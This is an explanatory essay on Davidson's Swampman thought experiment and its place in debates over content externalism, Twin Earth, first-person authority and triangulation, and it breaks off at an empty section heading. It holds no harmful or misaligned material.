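# Davidson's Swampman and First-Person Access to One's Own Mind

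## Mental content, externalism and first-person authority

Swampman is an imaginary creature that the American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in "Knowing One's Own Mind", his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. He gave the address in Los Angeles in March 1986 and published it in 1987. In the story, lightning destroys Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. Davidson claims that the replica means nothing by its words and has no thoughts. The story takes up only two short paragraphs. The essay is mainly about how people can know what they think without looking for evidence, even though what they think depends partly on things outside them. Davidson reprinted it in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), directly after "First Person Authority", an earlier paper on the same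 problem.

### Attitudes and their content

A woman looks out of the window, sees people under umbrellas, and picks up her own. She believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each is directed at something that can be true or false, such as that it is raining or that she stays dry. This is the attitude's content. If a farmer hopes that it is raining and a cricketer fears that it is, they have different attitudes with the same content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, a state's content is the way it represents the world as being, and a belief is true if the world is that way. Just as a note's message differs from its ink, content differs from the physical state that carries it, which is presumably some condition of the brain.

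Internalism is the view that physical duplicates must share all their mental content, such as what they believe. An internalist thinks of content as roughly like the shape of a penny, which any exact copy would share, rather than its location, which a copy need not share. Most people would probably side with the internalist if they considered the matter. Descartes seems to have assumed internalism when he supposed that all his beliefs might be just as they were even if the world were nothing like he believed it to be.

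Externalism is the view that mental content depends partly on things outside the thinker's body, so that two physically identical people could believe different things. Some externalists point to the thinker's surroundings, and others to how other people use words. Davidson was a historical externalist, who thought that content depends on the thinker's past causal interactions with the world.

### Twin Earth

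The best-known argument for externalism began as an argument about words. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, challenged two assumptions that he thought philosophers had never properly examined. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. He argued that nothing could satisfy both. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, made the same argument at greater length.

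Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours and where many of the inhabitants speak English. The liquid they call "water" is not H2O but a substance with a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. It quenches thirst, fills the lakes and falls as rain, and nobody can tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

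Putnam then considers both planets in about 1750, when neither had the chemistry to find this out. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth. They are alike in appearance, feelings and interior monologue, and neither knows what the liquid he calls "water" is made of. Putnam says that Oscar1's word "water" still applied to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ, just as in 1950, although nothing inside the two men accounts for the difference.

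Putnam argues that the word "water" had a definite extension even when no one could have checked it. A person who points to a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that people around him have generally called water. It may take a great deal of science to establish whether another sample is the same liquid. So an Englishman of 1750 who came across XYZ and called it "water" would have been mistaken, though nobody could yet have caught the mistake. If that is right, and if meaning determines extension, then in Putnam's phrase "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

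As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the water example has a flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so a man full of XYZ cannot be an exact duplicate of a man full of H2O. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet his word "elm" applied only to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the difference. If he had a molecule-for-molecule double on a planet where speakers had swapped the two words, the double would mean beech by "elm", even though their body chemistry was the same.

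The argument so far concerns language. Others, among them the American philosopher Tyler Burge, extended it to thoughts. In *Other Bodies*, Burge (1982) imagined an Earthman, Adam, who says to himself that he hopes there is some water within twenty miles. Adam's counterpart on Twin Earth says the same words to himself. But Adam hopes for water and the counterpart hopes for "twater", the name philosophers now give to XYZ. Their hopes therefore differ in content, and not only in which lakes they concern. Burge noted that Putnam had not drawn this conclusion and had even described the two Oscars as duplicates in their thoughts. The extension matters a good deal for self-knowledge, because if the argument applied only to the reference of words, a speaker could be ignorant of chemistry and still know perfectly well what she was thinking.

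### Burge's arthritis case

Burge (1979) had already given a different argument for externalism in *Individualism and the mental*. In his example, a man who has had arthritis for years has many true beliefs about it, but also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then asks us to imagine the same man with the same physical history from birth, the same pains, and the same words heard and spoken at the same times. The only difference is that the people around him use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the trouble in his thigh. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, so Burge concludes that the man there has no beliefs about arthritis, and that what he tells the doctor about his thigh may well be true.

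Davidson agreed with Putnam that what words mean depends partly on the circumstances in which people learn them, but he resisted Burge's account of belief. He used himself as an example, since he had long believed that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. Suppose that he and a better-informed friend, Arthur, both say "Carl has arthritis". On Burge's account, they express the same belief. Davidson argued that someone reporting their opinion to a doctor would want to add that Davidson had a peculiar idea of what arthritis is, which suggests that the report would not be quite right without the addition. He conceded that Burge could call the original report true but misleading. Davidson disagreed with Burge because he held that the content of one belief depends on the contents of many others, so no simple rule can identify a speaker's thought from a single word.

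Davidson had another reason, based on self-knowledge, to deny that communal usage fixes what we think with our words. Most of us only half-understand many words, so if communal usage did fix this, we would be partly wrong about our own beliefs all the time. Davidson thought this was incompatible with what we know about our knowledge of our own minds. This argument will persuade only readers who are already sure that self-knowledge extends that far.

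### Internalist replies and narrow content

Some philosophers reject both arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gabriel Segal thinks it odd to credit Burge's patient with the concept of arthritis. In Segal's view, the patient has his own concept, which he wrongly attaches to the English word, and he would have the same concept in either community. Against Putnam, Segal observes that people reason and act on ideas of kinds that do not exist, such as ghosts or phlogiston, and that the environment contributes nothing to these ideas.

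Others compromise by granting that ordinary content can vary between duplicates while holding that there is also narrow content, which physical duplicates always share, whatever their surroundings or past. One can therefore accept narrow content without being an internalist about ordinary beliefs. Putnam had drawn a related distinction between narrow and wide psychological states. Narrow states do not presuppose that anyone or anything exists besides the person who has them. Jealousy, as we normally speak of it, is wide because nobody can be jealous of a rival who does not exist.

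Narrow content is attractive because it would provide a single explanation for why Oscar1 and Oscar2 both reach for the glass when they are thirsty. It is harder to say what the shared content is. Jerry Fodor proposed that it is a function, a rule that yields a thought about water when the thinker is on Earth and a thought about twater when he is on Twin Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* records Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block's objection that such a rule is not really content because it has no truth conditions of its own.

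### First-person authority

When a person sincerely says "I believe it is raining", her listeners presume that she is right about what she believes, even if they can see that the sky is clear. They make no such presumption when she tells them what her brother believes. Davidson calls this first-person authority. He applies the term to what people say about their present attitudes and leaves aside pains and other sensations.

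Such claims do not normally rest on evidence. People seldom need to observe themselves to find out what they believe, and it would usually be strange to ask someone why she thinks she believes that it is raining. Sometimes, though, people learn what they think by noticing what they say and do. First-person authority is also fallible, since people deceive themselves, and what others observe can overturn what a person says about her own mind. Davidson claims that such errors cannot be the standard case. He adds that a person who makes them never loses her special claim to be right about her own attitudes, whereas an eyewitness who keeps getting things wrong loses his credibility.

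First-person authority often covers only part of what someone says. If a man says he has noticed that the house is on fire, he has special authority on whether he believes it is burning, but not on whether it is. Davidson thinks the responsibility is mixed on whether the fire caused his belief in the right way.

People speak about their own minds without relying on evidence, but this does not explain why their word carries special authority, since claims made without evidence are not generally more trustworthy than claims made with it. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied that there was anything to explain. He held that people find out about themselves just as they find out about others, and do better only because they are usually in a better position to observe. Davidson thought Ryle was obviously wrong about the facts, but agreed that appealing to a special way of knowing would not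 explain the authority.

*Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) uses the current terms "privileged" and "peculiar" to distinguish two kinds of access to one's own mind. Access is privileged when a person's beliefs about her own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other minds or everyday objects. It is peculiar when she forms those beliefs by a method that others cannot use in the same way. *Knowing Our Own Minds* (Wright, Smith and Macdonald, 2000) similarly distinguishes knowing one's mind in a different way from being regarded by others as the person who knows it best. Ryle accepted that people have a modest advantage in knowing their own minds but denied that they have a special method. Access can also be peculiar without being privileged. In a dark room I can feel where my arm is, as nobody else can, but a bystander with a torch may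 judge its position better. Davidson held that we know our own thoughts in a way others do not, without evidence, but he refused to attribute our being right to an inner faculty of observation.

### The puzzle

Externalism appears to conflict with first-person authority. Davidson illustrates this with his own version of Twin Earth. A woman on Earth faces a glass of water and says to herself, "Here's a glass of water". Her twin says the same words to herself in front of a glass of twater. Both are sincere and speak the truth, so they believe different things. But neither knows the chemistry, and nothing she has experienced or noticed around her would show her which of the two beliefs she has. So it seems that neither knows what she thinks.

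The argument that externalism undermines first-person authority needs three premises: outside facts help determine what I think, I may not know those facts, and I can know what I think only if I can tell my thought apart from my twin's. Davidson's solution is to reject the picture of the mind that makes the third premise seem unavoidable.

Davidson called the apparent result "a transposed image of Cartesian skepticism". Descartes's sceptic is sure of the contents of his own mind and doubts whether anything outside matches them. In the transposed version, beliefs about the world are mostly true, but it is doubtful which beliefs they are. A woman who learned the word "water" among lakes of water is probably right when she thinks there is water in the glass, and so is a woman who learned it among lakes of twater, because each woman's surroundings helped give her beliefs their content. Either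 woman could find out which belief she has by studying chemistry and tracing which liquid she grew up with, but she would then be learning about her own belief as a stranger might.

Philosophers disagree about how much this would take away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), following Alex Byrne, says the immediate threat is to peculiar access. A person might lose her armchair knowledge of her thoughts, which she can gain by reflection or introspection without investigating the outside world, but still be better placed than anyone else to know them. Andrew Woodfield, whom Davidson quotes, went further, writing that a third person might be better placed than the thinker to know which thought the thinker was having. A visiting chemist who had followed Oscar1 from childhood would be a fair example.

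Some philosophers accepted that externalism undermines first-person authority, but drew opposite conclusions. Putnam allowed that speakers do not in general fully know what determines the meanings of their words. John Searle kept meanings in the head, and seems to have agreed that authority would be lost if they were anywhere else. Another way to protect authority is to appeal to narrow content, which duplicates share whatever their surroundings. Davidson thought this missed the question, which was how people have authority over their beliefs and desires as we ordinarily describe them. Authority over some narrower state would not explain that.

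Davidson introduced Swampman in the essay just before the example of the two women and their glasses. He had credited Putnam with showing that two people might be in identical physical states and yet mean different things by the same words. He supposed that some of his audience were tired of Putnam's double, and offered a replacement that he said avoids some irrelevant difficulties in the original but brings new problems. He did not list the difficulties, though the water in Oscar's body is an obvious candidate. The Swampman story has no second planet or second community of speakers, so any difference between Davidson and his replica must come from their pasts. He later wrote that the example shows "more directly" than Putnam's or Burge's that people alike in every relevant physical respect can differ in what they mean or think. But he returned to Twin Earth to explain the threat to self-knowledge,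 since both parties there have thoughts that they might fail to know.

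## The swampman case: what it stipulates and what Davidson concludes

Davidson imagines that he is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it, breaks his body down into its elements and turns the tree into a replica of him. The replica leaves the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. When it runs into his friends, it seems to know who they are and to answer them in English. It then settles in his house, where it apparently goes on writing about radical interpretation, Davidson's name for working out what a speaker means and believes from behaviour and circumstances alone.

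Retellings often add details to this. In a common version, Davidson is hiking through the swamp when lightning kills him, and a second bolt strikes elsewhere and assembles the replica. Davidson mentions only one bolt, which hits the tree, and does not say what he was doing in the swamp. These additions don't affect the argument, but it does matter that the replica forms "entirely by coincidence" and "out of different molecules".

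If the replica were made of the molecules of Davidson's old body, a reader could say that the lightning had taken him apart and put him back together, so the creature walking home would be Davidson, with his past. The coincidence matters for a similar reason. If a machine had scanned Davidson and built a copy, the copy's brain would depend on his, and so indirectly on the friends and houses he had known. Someone could then argue that the copy had inherited his past, much as a photocopy of a letter still carries the writer's news. Because the replica forms by coincidence, nothing in its brain is there because of anything Davidson saw or did.

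Davidson stipulates that the copy appears by coincidence, but the timing makes this easy to forget. Gregory Kusnick, commenting on Language Log's *Retraction Watch* (2023), objected that when one brain vanishes just as its copy appears, there seems to be a causal connection. He preferred to imagine gas molecules that happen to form a copy of someone's brain long after the heat death of the universe. That version avoids the apparent causal connection, but the brain could not meet the original person's friends, as Swampman does.

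Davidson chooses his verbs carefully. The replica "seems to recognize" his friends and "seems to write" articles. He says outright only that it moves about, meets people and occupies the house, all of which a thing without a mind could do, so his description doesn't assume the mind he is about to deny it. He also calls the replica "it", though he slips into "he" in a footnote. Another commenter on Language Log suspected that Davidson chose the pronoun to make Swampman seem alien, and it may well make some readers less inclined to think Swampman has a mind.

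### Earlier replicas and a comic-book monster

Davidson says in the footnote that the American philosopher Stephen Stich had used a very similar example. Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, imagined a technology for building atom-for-atom copies of living people. He used it to state a principle that he thought guided much of psychology, namely that a theory that explains behaviour should mention only properties that a person shares with any such copy. He added that an accidental copy would serve just as well.

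Stich credits his replica with beliefs. He believes that he has tasted a bottle of Château d'Yquem 1962, and would say so if asked. His replica would give the same answer, but its belief is false, because it has only just come into existence and has never tasted any wine. Since one belief is true and the other false, Stich counts them as different beliefs. He concludes that, if the principle is right, the belief that one has tasted this wine can play no part in explaining what either of them says. In an appendix, he concedes that people also count beliefs in another way. Two candidates who each expect to win an election have, in one ordinary sense, the same belief, though at most one of them is right.

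When Davidson wrote, philosophers had already published cases of physical replicas with different beliefs and of a replica with no beliefs. In 1984 the American philosopher Ruth Millikan imagined randomly moving molecules coming together, by cosmic accident, to form the reader's exact double. The double, she said, would have no ideas, beliefs, intentions, fears or hopes. Her paper *On Swampkinds* (1996) quotes this passage next to Davidson's.

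Millikan and Davidson reach the same verdict for different reasons. Davidson is concerned with the replica's lack of a personal past, and Millikan mainly with its lack of ancestors. On her view, an organ's purpose depends on its evolutionary history. Swampman's brain has no such history, so nothing determines whether Swampman is using it correctly, and she infers that Swampman does not think at all.

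Neither Stich's example nor Millikan's has a swamp. Some writers say that Davidson took his from Swamp Thing, a comic-book monster created by Len Wein and Bernie Wrightson in 1971. In *Superhero Thought Experiments*, Gavaler and Goldberg (2019) found no evidence that Davidson had read Alan Moore's version of the comic, but they showed that the dates allow it. Moore's version ran from 1984 to 1987, so Davidson could have read it before he gave his address in March 1986, though only in single issues, because the first collected volume came out after the address was in print. The 1982 film *Swamp Thing* would also fit the dates, according to Language Log.

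The stories are also rather different. Swamp Thing is a walking mass of vegetation that nobody would mistake for the dead scientist. In Moore's version, as Gavaler and Goldberg describe it, swamp plants eat the scientist's body and take on his consciousness, becoming a plant that thinks it is him. That creature is a new being, like Swampman, but its memories come from the scientist, and Davidson's story excludes any such connection. Swamp monsters had also been around since Theodore Sturgeon's story "It" in 1940. The claim that Swamp Thing inspired Swampman is a guess, and even if it is correct, it explains only the swamp setting.

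### From "cannot remember" to "has no thoughts"

Davidson first concludes that his replica cannot recognise his friends, or anything else, because it "never cognized anything in the first place", and that it cannot know their names or remember his house. He then says it cannot mean what he does by the word "house". He goes further when he says that he does not see how it can mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts. A reader can accept the earlier conclusions without accepting this last one.

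Swampman cannot remember the house because of what "remember" means. Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, explains this with a definition from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A property is "rooted" outside the time at which a thing has it if the thing could not have it then without also existing at some earlier or later time. Being divorced and taking a second holiday in the same resort are examples. Nobody could be divorced in the first moment of her existence, however closely she resembled a divorced woman. Remembering one's father and recognising a friend are also rooted in the past, so a new Swampman can do neither.

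We don't need a theory of the mind to see this, and Stich accepted it even though he held that his replica would have beliefs. He said that a replica made long after the Watergate hearings could not remember seeing them on television, though it might think it did. He called remembering, knowing and seeing "hybrid" properties. Each seems to combine something purely psychological, such as seeming to remember, with something further, such as the right causal link to the event. So the meaning of "remember" does not rule out Swampman having any number of vivid but mistaken beliefs about Davidson's past.

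It is less clear whether knowing a friend's name is rooted in the past. Leclerc thinks knowing the meaning of a word is, and cites Ryle's remark that in one important sense to know something is to have learned it and not forgotten it. But it is not obviously contradictory to say that a creature might come into existence already knowing a little English, as it would be to say that it came into existence already divorced. It would take an argument to show that the first claim is false.

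The claim about the word "house" also needs an argument. Davidson's reason is that Swampman never learned the sound in circumstances that could have given it "the right meaning—or any meaning at all". The claim that the word has no meaning is much stronger than the claim that it lacks the right one. If what a word means depends partly on how the speaker learned it, as Davidson and Putnam thought, then Swampman's "house" may well differ in meaning from Davidson's, but it does not follow that it means nothing. Perhaps Swampman's disposition to say "house" when it sees a house is enough to give the word some meaning. To rule this out, Davidson has to hold that present dispositions cannot give a word meaning without a suitable past.

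Davidson's final claim concerns only meaning and thought. He does not say in this passage that Swampman is unconscious or feels nothing, though some readers have taken him to say so.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the strongest claim, and the use to which Davidson puts it, can be set out like this:

1. When it comes into existence, Swampman is an exact physical replica of Davidson.
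2. At that moment Swampman has had no causal dealings with anything in the world.
3. A creature can mean something by its words, or have thoughts, only if its words and thoughts rest on its past causal dealings with things in the world. **(This is the disputed premise.)**
4. So Swampman means nothing by its words and has no thoughts.
5. Just before the lightning struck, Davidson meant things by his words and had thoughts.
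6. So a thinker's exact physical replica may have no thoughts, and internalism is false.

Davidson stipulates steps 1 and 2, and step 5 is hardly open to doubt. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 alone, so it would still follow if the lightning had produced a creature that didn't resemble Davidson. The resemblance matters only at the end, where it makes the case a counterexample to internalism.

The conclusion therefore depends on step 3, which the story does not independently support. An internalist can reply that Swampman thinks what Davidson thought, since the two are physically alike, and that step 3 must be false. Davidson did not expect the story to settle the dispute. Later in the essay he claims that all thought and language must rest on "direct historical connections" between people and things, and he says his arguments for this require no science fiction or thought experiments. Those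 arguments concern how people learn words and how an interpreter could find out what a speaker means.

Davidson's premise allows that a person can learn to use the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon. It requires only that her thought and language as a whole have a foundation in direct contact with things, and she has seen many other things. A new Swampman has seen nothing, so Davidson denies that it has any thoughts at all.

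Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig think that Davidson should not have accepted the premise. *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking* (2019) summarises their criticism. They observe that a radical interpreter matches what a speaker says with what is going on around her, and does not need to know how she learned her words. Such an interpreter would understand Swampman and Davidson equally easily, so they regard the story as, on the face of it, a non sequitur. This is a particular problem for Davidson because he usually treated the radical interpreter's standpoint as basic, but it leaves open whether the premise is true.

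### What Swampman could acquire in time

In the footnote that mentions Stich, Davidson says he is not suggesting that "an object accidentally or artificially created could not think". He writes that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history that would make sense of the claim that it is speaking or thinking of things in the world.

Davidson does not say in the footnote how much time Swampman would need to acquire thoughts, or whether they would arrive one by one or all together. By its second day Swampman has a past, so Chisholm's definition no longer prevents it from recognising a friend it met on the first. But if it had no thoughts on the first day, it is doubtful that it cognised the friend then, and so doubtful that it can recognise him now. A defender of Davidson needs to explain how encounters that begin without thought can eventually make thought possible. Human infants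 presumably go through the same transition, so the difficulty is not unique to Swampman.

Millikan agrees with Davidson that a thought refers to something only if the thinker has the right personal history. She thinks evolutionary history is also needed, to determine how the personal history fixes what the thought is about. Gaining experience over time would therefore do less for her double than for Davidson's, because her double would still lack the ancestors needed for an evolutionary history.

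The scope of the argument is also unclear, because Davidson speaks in the footnote of thinking of "items in the world" but denies in the main text that Swampman has any thoughts. It is not obvious why a creature would need a history with houses and friends to think that two and two make four. Davidson could answer that beliefs depend on one another for their content, so a creature with no beliefs about the world around it would have no beliefs about numbers either. But then the argument needs this view as well as the premise about history.

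### How the case differs from Twin Earth

Davidson's conclusion requires a stronger assumption than the Twin Earth case does, because it denies that Swampman can think at all, while Oscar1 and Oscar2 can both think, Oscar1 about water and Oscar2 about twater.

To accept the verdict on Twin Earth, a reader has to agree that different surroundings can give physically identical people different thoughts. She need not decide whether present or past surroundings matter, because Oscar1 has always lived among lakes of water and Oscar2 among lakes of twater. She does have to decide about Swampman, which has all of Davidson's present surroundings, including water, houses and friends, but lacks his past. If she thinks present surroundings are enough, she will say that Swampman soon thinks about water much as Davidson did. She can therefore be an externalist and accept everything Putnam says about the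 Oscars while rejecting Davidson's conclusion.

Davidson foresaw that Putnam might not accept his conclusion about Swampman. Putnam had called it "absurd" to suppose that two people who were physically alike in the relevant ways could be in even slightly different psychological states. Davidson thought it would be a mistake to be sure that they disagreed, because it was not yet clear what Putnam meant by a psychological state. If Putnam meant only narrow states, he had not denied that Swampman might lack ordinary beliefs.

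Davidson claimed more than he needed to refute internalism. If Swampman's word "house" differs at all in meaning from Davidson's, physical replicas can differ in what they mean. Someone who can't believe that Swampman has no thoughts could still accept this weaker result.

### Could Swampman pass for Davidson?

Critics have also questioned the story itself, which Davidson reportedly came to regret. Millikan asks, as comic relief, whether Swampman is physically possible. She reports that biologists say large molecules such as haemoglobin will not form just because the right ingredients collide, since they need long chains of reactions in the right order. Physicists seem more permissive, because physical processes at the smallest scale can run in either direction. If Davidson's body could decay into the swamp, reversing the motion of every particle would make a body rise out of it. But that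 body would run backwards, with its cells growing younger, light streaming out of its eyes, and memories of movements it was about to make. This joke concerns only one way of producing Swampman. Davidson's argument is about what thought requires, so he needs only a coherent description of a replica without a past.

*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking* argues that a being that came into existence in an instant, in a different place from Davidson, would be so confused that anyone could tell the two apart. Davidson was standing near the tree, and Swampman appears where the tree was. If its brain matches his exactly, it contains information about where he was standing, how he was holding himself and what he could see, all of which is wrong for Swampman. On this account, Swampman would not calmly go home and write articles. It might start life insane and never recover.

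Following William James, the paper holds that the present as we experience it has some duration, and argues that a being that has only just appeared has no present. Such a being also could not be moving, because movement takes time. So even if it matched Davidson perfectly at an instant, something true of Davidson would not be true of it.

One reply is that the physical description Swampman has to match includes motion. Physicists normally specify a system's state by giving velocities as well as positions, because positions alone do not determine what will happen next. If a nerve signal was halfway down Davidson's arm, the replica would have a signal at the same point, travelling at the same speed. The paper answers that an infinitely thin snapshot of the universe contains no motion, but Davidson never says that his replica matches him only in such a snapshot. The paper adds that its argument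 needs only a "metaphorical" sense in which we are moving through time and Swampman is not, though it is hard to see how a lack of metaphorical motion could make anyone stagger or forget the way home.

The difference in position is easier to remove. Davidson could have stood between two clumps of trees so similar that the view from either spot was the same, or Swampman could appear exactly where Davidson had been standing. The paper says that putting Swampman in the same place would help, but that he would then be Davidson under another name. That follows, however, because the paper gives Swampman Davidson's past as well as his place. A replica formed by coincidence from different molecules on the spot where Davidson had stood would still have no past.

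If the lightning had instead knocked Davidson unconscious and thrown him to where the tree was, he would have woken up puzzled, looked around and gone home. A creature in the same physical condition should do the same. The paper replies that Swampman would be much more disoriented, because it came into existence all at once and never travelled from one place to the other. But if Swampman and the waking Davidson are physically alike and in the same spot, any extra confusion would have to come from something other than their bodies and surroundings. The paper does conclude that something is wrong with physicalism. Anyone who thinks that physical causes, chance aside, determine how a body moves can therefore reject the objection.

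Davidson told the story loosely. He says that Swampman "moves exactly as I did", but the same steps from a different starting point might take it into the water. He must mean that it moves as he would have moved from there. His argument would still work if Swampman were bewildered for its first hour, because no part of it concerns behaviour. The flawless imitation is there to make readers consider Swampman's missing past. If Swampman babbled, they might deny that it could think simply because its brain seemed faulty.

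Leclerc doubts the flawless imitation for a different reason. Fluent speakers keep producing new sentences, and he argues that to do this they must judge that a new situation is similar enough to earlier ones to justify using the same words. Swampman has been in no earlier situations. Leclerc asks how it could even intend to use words whose meanings it never learned, in sentences it does not understand.

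Davidson can answer that Swampman needs no such intention, because its brain is in the same condition as his was and will send the same signals to its fingers. This keeps the story consistent, but it means we can't explain what Swampman does in the way we ordinarily explain what people do. If Davidson had lived to write one more article, we would have explained its words partly by what he believed about interpretation, but if Swampman typed the same words, we would have to explain them without mentioning any belief.

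## Why Davidson thinks thought requires a causal history

Davidson supports his premise that thought and meaning rest on past causal dealings with the world by asking how anyone could find out what another person means. In his simplest example, from "Knowing One's Own Mind", a speaker accepts a certain sentence as true only when she sees the moon. The sentence probably means something like "There's the moon", and the thought she expresses with it is probably that the moon is there. Davidson says only that the sentence is "apt to" mean this, since people believe what others tell them and make mistakes, such as taking a street lamp for the moon on a foggy night.

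### How causes give words their content

Someone who works out what the moon sentence means in this way is a radical interpreter. She can see what is happening nearby, and Davidson assumes she can tell which sentences the speaker accepts as true. But people accept a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig (2011) gives the example of a speaker, Karla, who accepts a certain sentence when, and only when, some condition holds. If the condition is rain, Karla may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. To choose between such possibilities, the interpreter assumes that Karla is mostly right about her surroundings and mostly consistent. Davidson calls this the principle of charity.

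In "Epistemology Externalized" (1991), Davidson describes an interpreter working out what a speaker means by "raton". The speaker says it whenever he faces a nearby mouse in good light, and less reliably in poor light. The interpreter supposes that the word means mouse, but she has to check what else prompts it. If squirrels do, she is wrong. If a clockwork mouse does, she can show the speaker the mechanism. If he then takes the word back, he had made a mistake, but if he goes on saying "raton", his word covers clockwork mice as well.

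Davidson thinks meaning is public, so an interpreter's best guess about what a speaker means must be right once the interpreter has all the evidence. A speaker who wants others to understand her has to give them the clues they need, so nobody can mean something by her words that no one else could work out. Davidson also uses this idea to explain first-person authority.

Children learn many of their first words by ostension, in which someone shows them a thing and says the word. In *Externalisms*, a paper he gave at Karlovy Vary in 1996 and published in 2001, Davidson points out that for the child the sound gets its meaning from the things the teacher shows, though the teacher may think she is passing on a meaning the word already has. If a careless teacher points at fake cows, the child's word "cow" applies to the fakes, whatever everyone else means by it. These first examples cannot be misuses,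 because they set the standard by which the child's later uses can be wrong.

Davidson's best reason for requiring a causal history is that thoughts can be mistaken. If the content of a thought depended only on what was causing it now, nobody could have a false thought about water. A man who looked at a glass of gin and thought it was water would be thinking about gin, and he would be right. On Davidson's account, the man's mistaken thought is about water because he has dealt with water many times before.

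An opponent can explain the same mistake without mentioning the past. The man would take back the word "water" if he tasted the gin, just as Davidson's speaker might take back "raton" after seeing the clockwork. So perhaps the man's present dispositions, the ways he is ready to react, are enough to determine what he is thinking about. Davidson answers this in *Turing's Test*, with an answer he credits to Putnam. He imagines creatures called "cogs" that are not dogs but look exactly like them. A speaker who has learned the word "dog" among cogs will apply it to dogs too, and will have the same dispositions as the rest of us. Davidson says that this speaker's word nevertheless applies only to cogs, and that the speaker is mistaken when he calls a dog a "dog".

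Readers who accept Putnam's verdict on the two Oscars will probably accept this one, which implies that speakers with the same dispositions but different pasts can mean different things. But the example does not show that a speaker with no relevant past, such as Swampman, means nothing. Davidson moves quickly from the claim that a computer that has never encountered a dog cannot mean dog by "dog" to the claim that there is no reason to think it means anything.

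One could try to fill the gap by arguing that only the past settles whether a creature's word "dog" applies to dogs or to cogs, so without a past nothing settles it. But the word might then apply to both, in which case the creature would still mean something by it, though something unusual.

### Why one belief requires many

Davidson thinks no creature could have just one belief. In "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), he says that mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but do not have the concept of a cat. To have it, a creature must understand that it could mistake something else for a cat. It must also know a fair amount about cats, for instance that they are animals and can move about freely, though Davidson says there is no fixed list of what it must know. A mouse with the right vocal cords could learn to say "cheese", but he thinks the word would mean nothing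 when the mouse said it.

Beliefs depend on one another, so we cannot tell what each one is about from its cause alone. Davidson imagines someone who knows what a guanaco is, and that it is not a llama, but who regularly says "That's a guanaco" when he sees a llama. Llamas cause his belief, but it is about guanacos because of the other things he believes. Those other beliefs must ultimately rest on things he has actually encountered.

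On Davidson's view, seeing one house could not give Swampman a thought about a house, because Swampman would also need many other thoughts, about things like doors, weather and the people who live in houses.

### Where on the causal chain a thought's object lies

When a child sees a table and says "table", the table is only one cause of what the child says. Light travels from the table to the child's eyes, and signals travel from the eyes to the brain. Earlier, a carpenter made the table from a tree. Burge had said that the content of a perceptual belief depends on its normal cause. In *Externalisms*, Davidson objects that the normal cause could be anything from the stimulation of nerve endings to the big bang.

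In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson introduces the problem with a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. We naturally say that the dog is responding to the bell. But the same air vibrations would make it salivate without a bell, and so would the same activity in its nerves. The nearest cause seems to be the best candidate for what the dog is responding to, because more can go wrong between a distant cause and the response. By the same reasoning, a child's word "table" would be about events at the surface of the child's body.

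Davidson's solution is triangulation. Suppose a teacher and a child are looking at the same table. The child responds to tables in similar ways, and the teacher finds both the tables and the child's responses similar. Different light reaches their eyes, and they share no nerves, but if we trace the causes back from each of them, the two lines meet at the table. This common cause is what the child is responding to. Davidson insists that a second creature is needed for there to be an answer to what the first is responding to, and not only for us to find that answer. He adds that evolution helped make us find tables, rather than patterns of light, similar to one another, but unlike some philosophers, he does not derive content from a history of natural selection.

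A common cause does not obviously single out the table, because the carpenter and the tree are common causes too. Davidson therefore needs the nearest common cause, but even at that distance the teacher and child share more than one. Verheggen (2019), in *Donald Davidson*, separates this problem of "aspect" from the problem of distance, since two people who see a rabbit run past also see its fur and its speed. On her reading of Davidson, they can settle which of these a word is about only by talking to each other, disagreeing about particular cases and resolving at least some of the disagreements. Ludwig argues that appealing to a common cause helps Davidson very little.

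Davidson thinks some form of triangulation is necessary for thought but not sufficient, because a thinker also needs the idea of being wrong. One of his examples of triangulation in *Externalisms* is a pair of lionesses hunting a gazelle, each watching both the gazelle and the other lioness. Suppose one person says "cow" and another says "vache" whenever cows are nearby. If one day only one of them speaks, they can notice the difference, which gives them an opportunity to think that someone has made a mistake. According to Davidson, they can take this opportunity only if they can communicate in language. He admits that this answer is not very helpful, because anyone who has language already has thoughts. He doubts that we can explain how creatures come to have the idea of error.

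Ludwig questions whether anyone needs a second person to get the idea that a belief can be false. He imagines seeing what he takes to be a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, he sees only a small withered tree. He knows that men do not turn into trees, so he has to give up one of his beliefs, and he can conclude that the earlier one was false. If Ludwig is right, Swampman could discover its own mistakes before meeting anyone. Davidson would presumably reply that the example assumes the walker already has beliefs.

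If Davidson is right, Swampman lacks a history of interacting with other people as well as with things. Davidson accepts the consequence that someone who had spent his whole life alone on an island could not have a language, however many trees and goats he had dealt with.

### Swampman's word "house" over time

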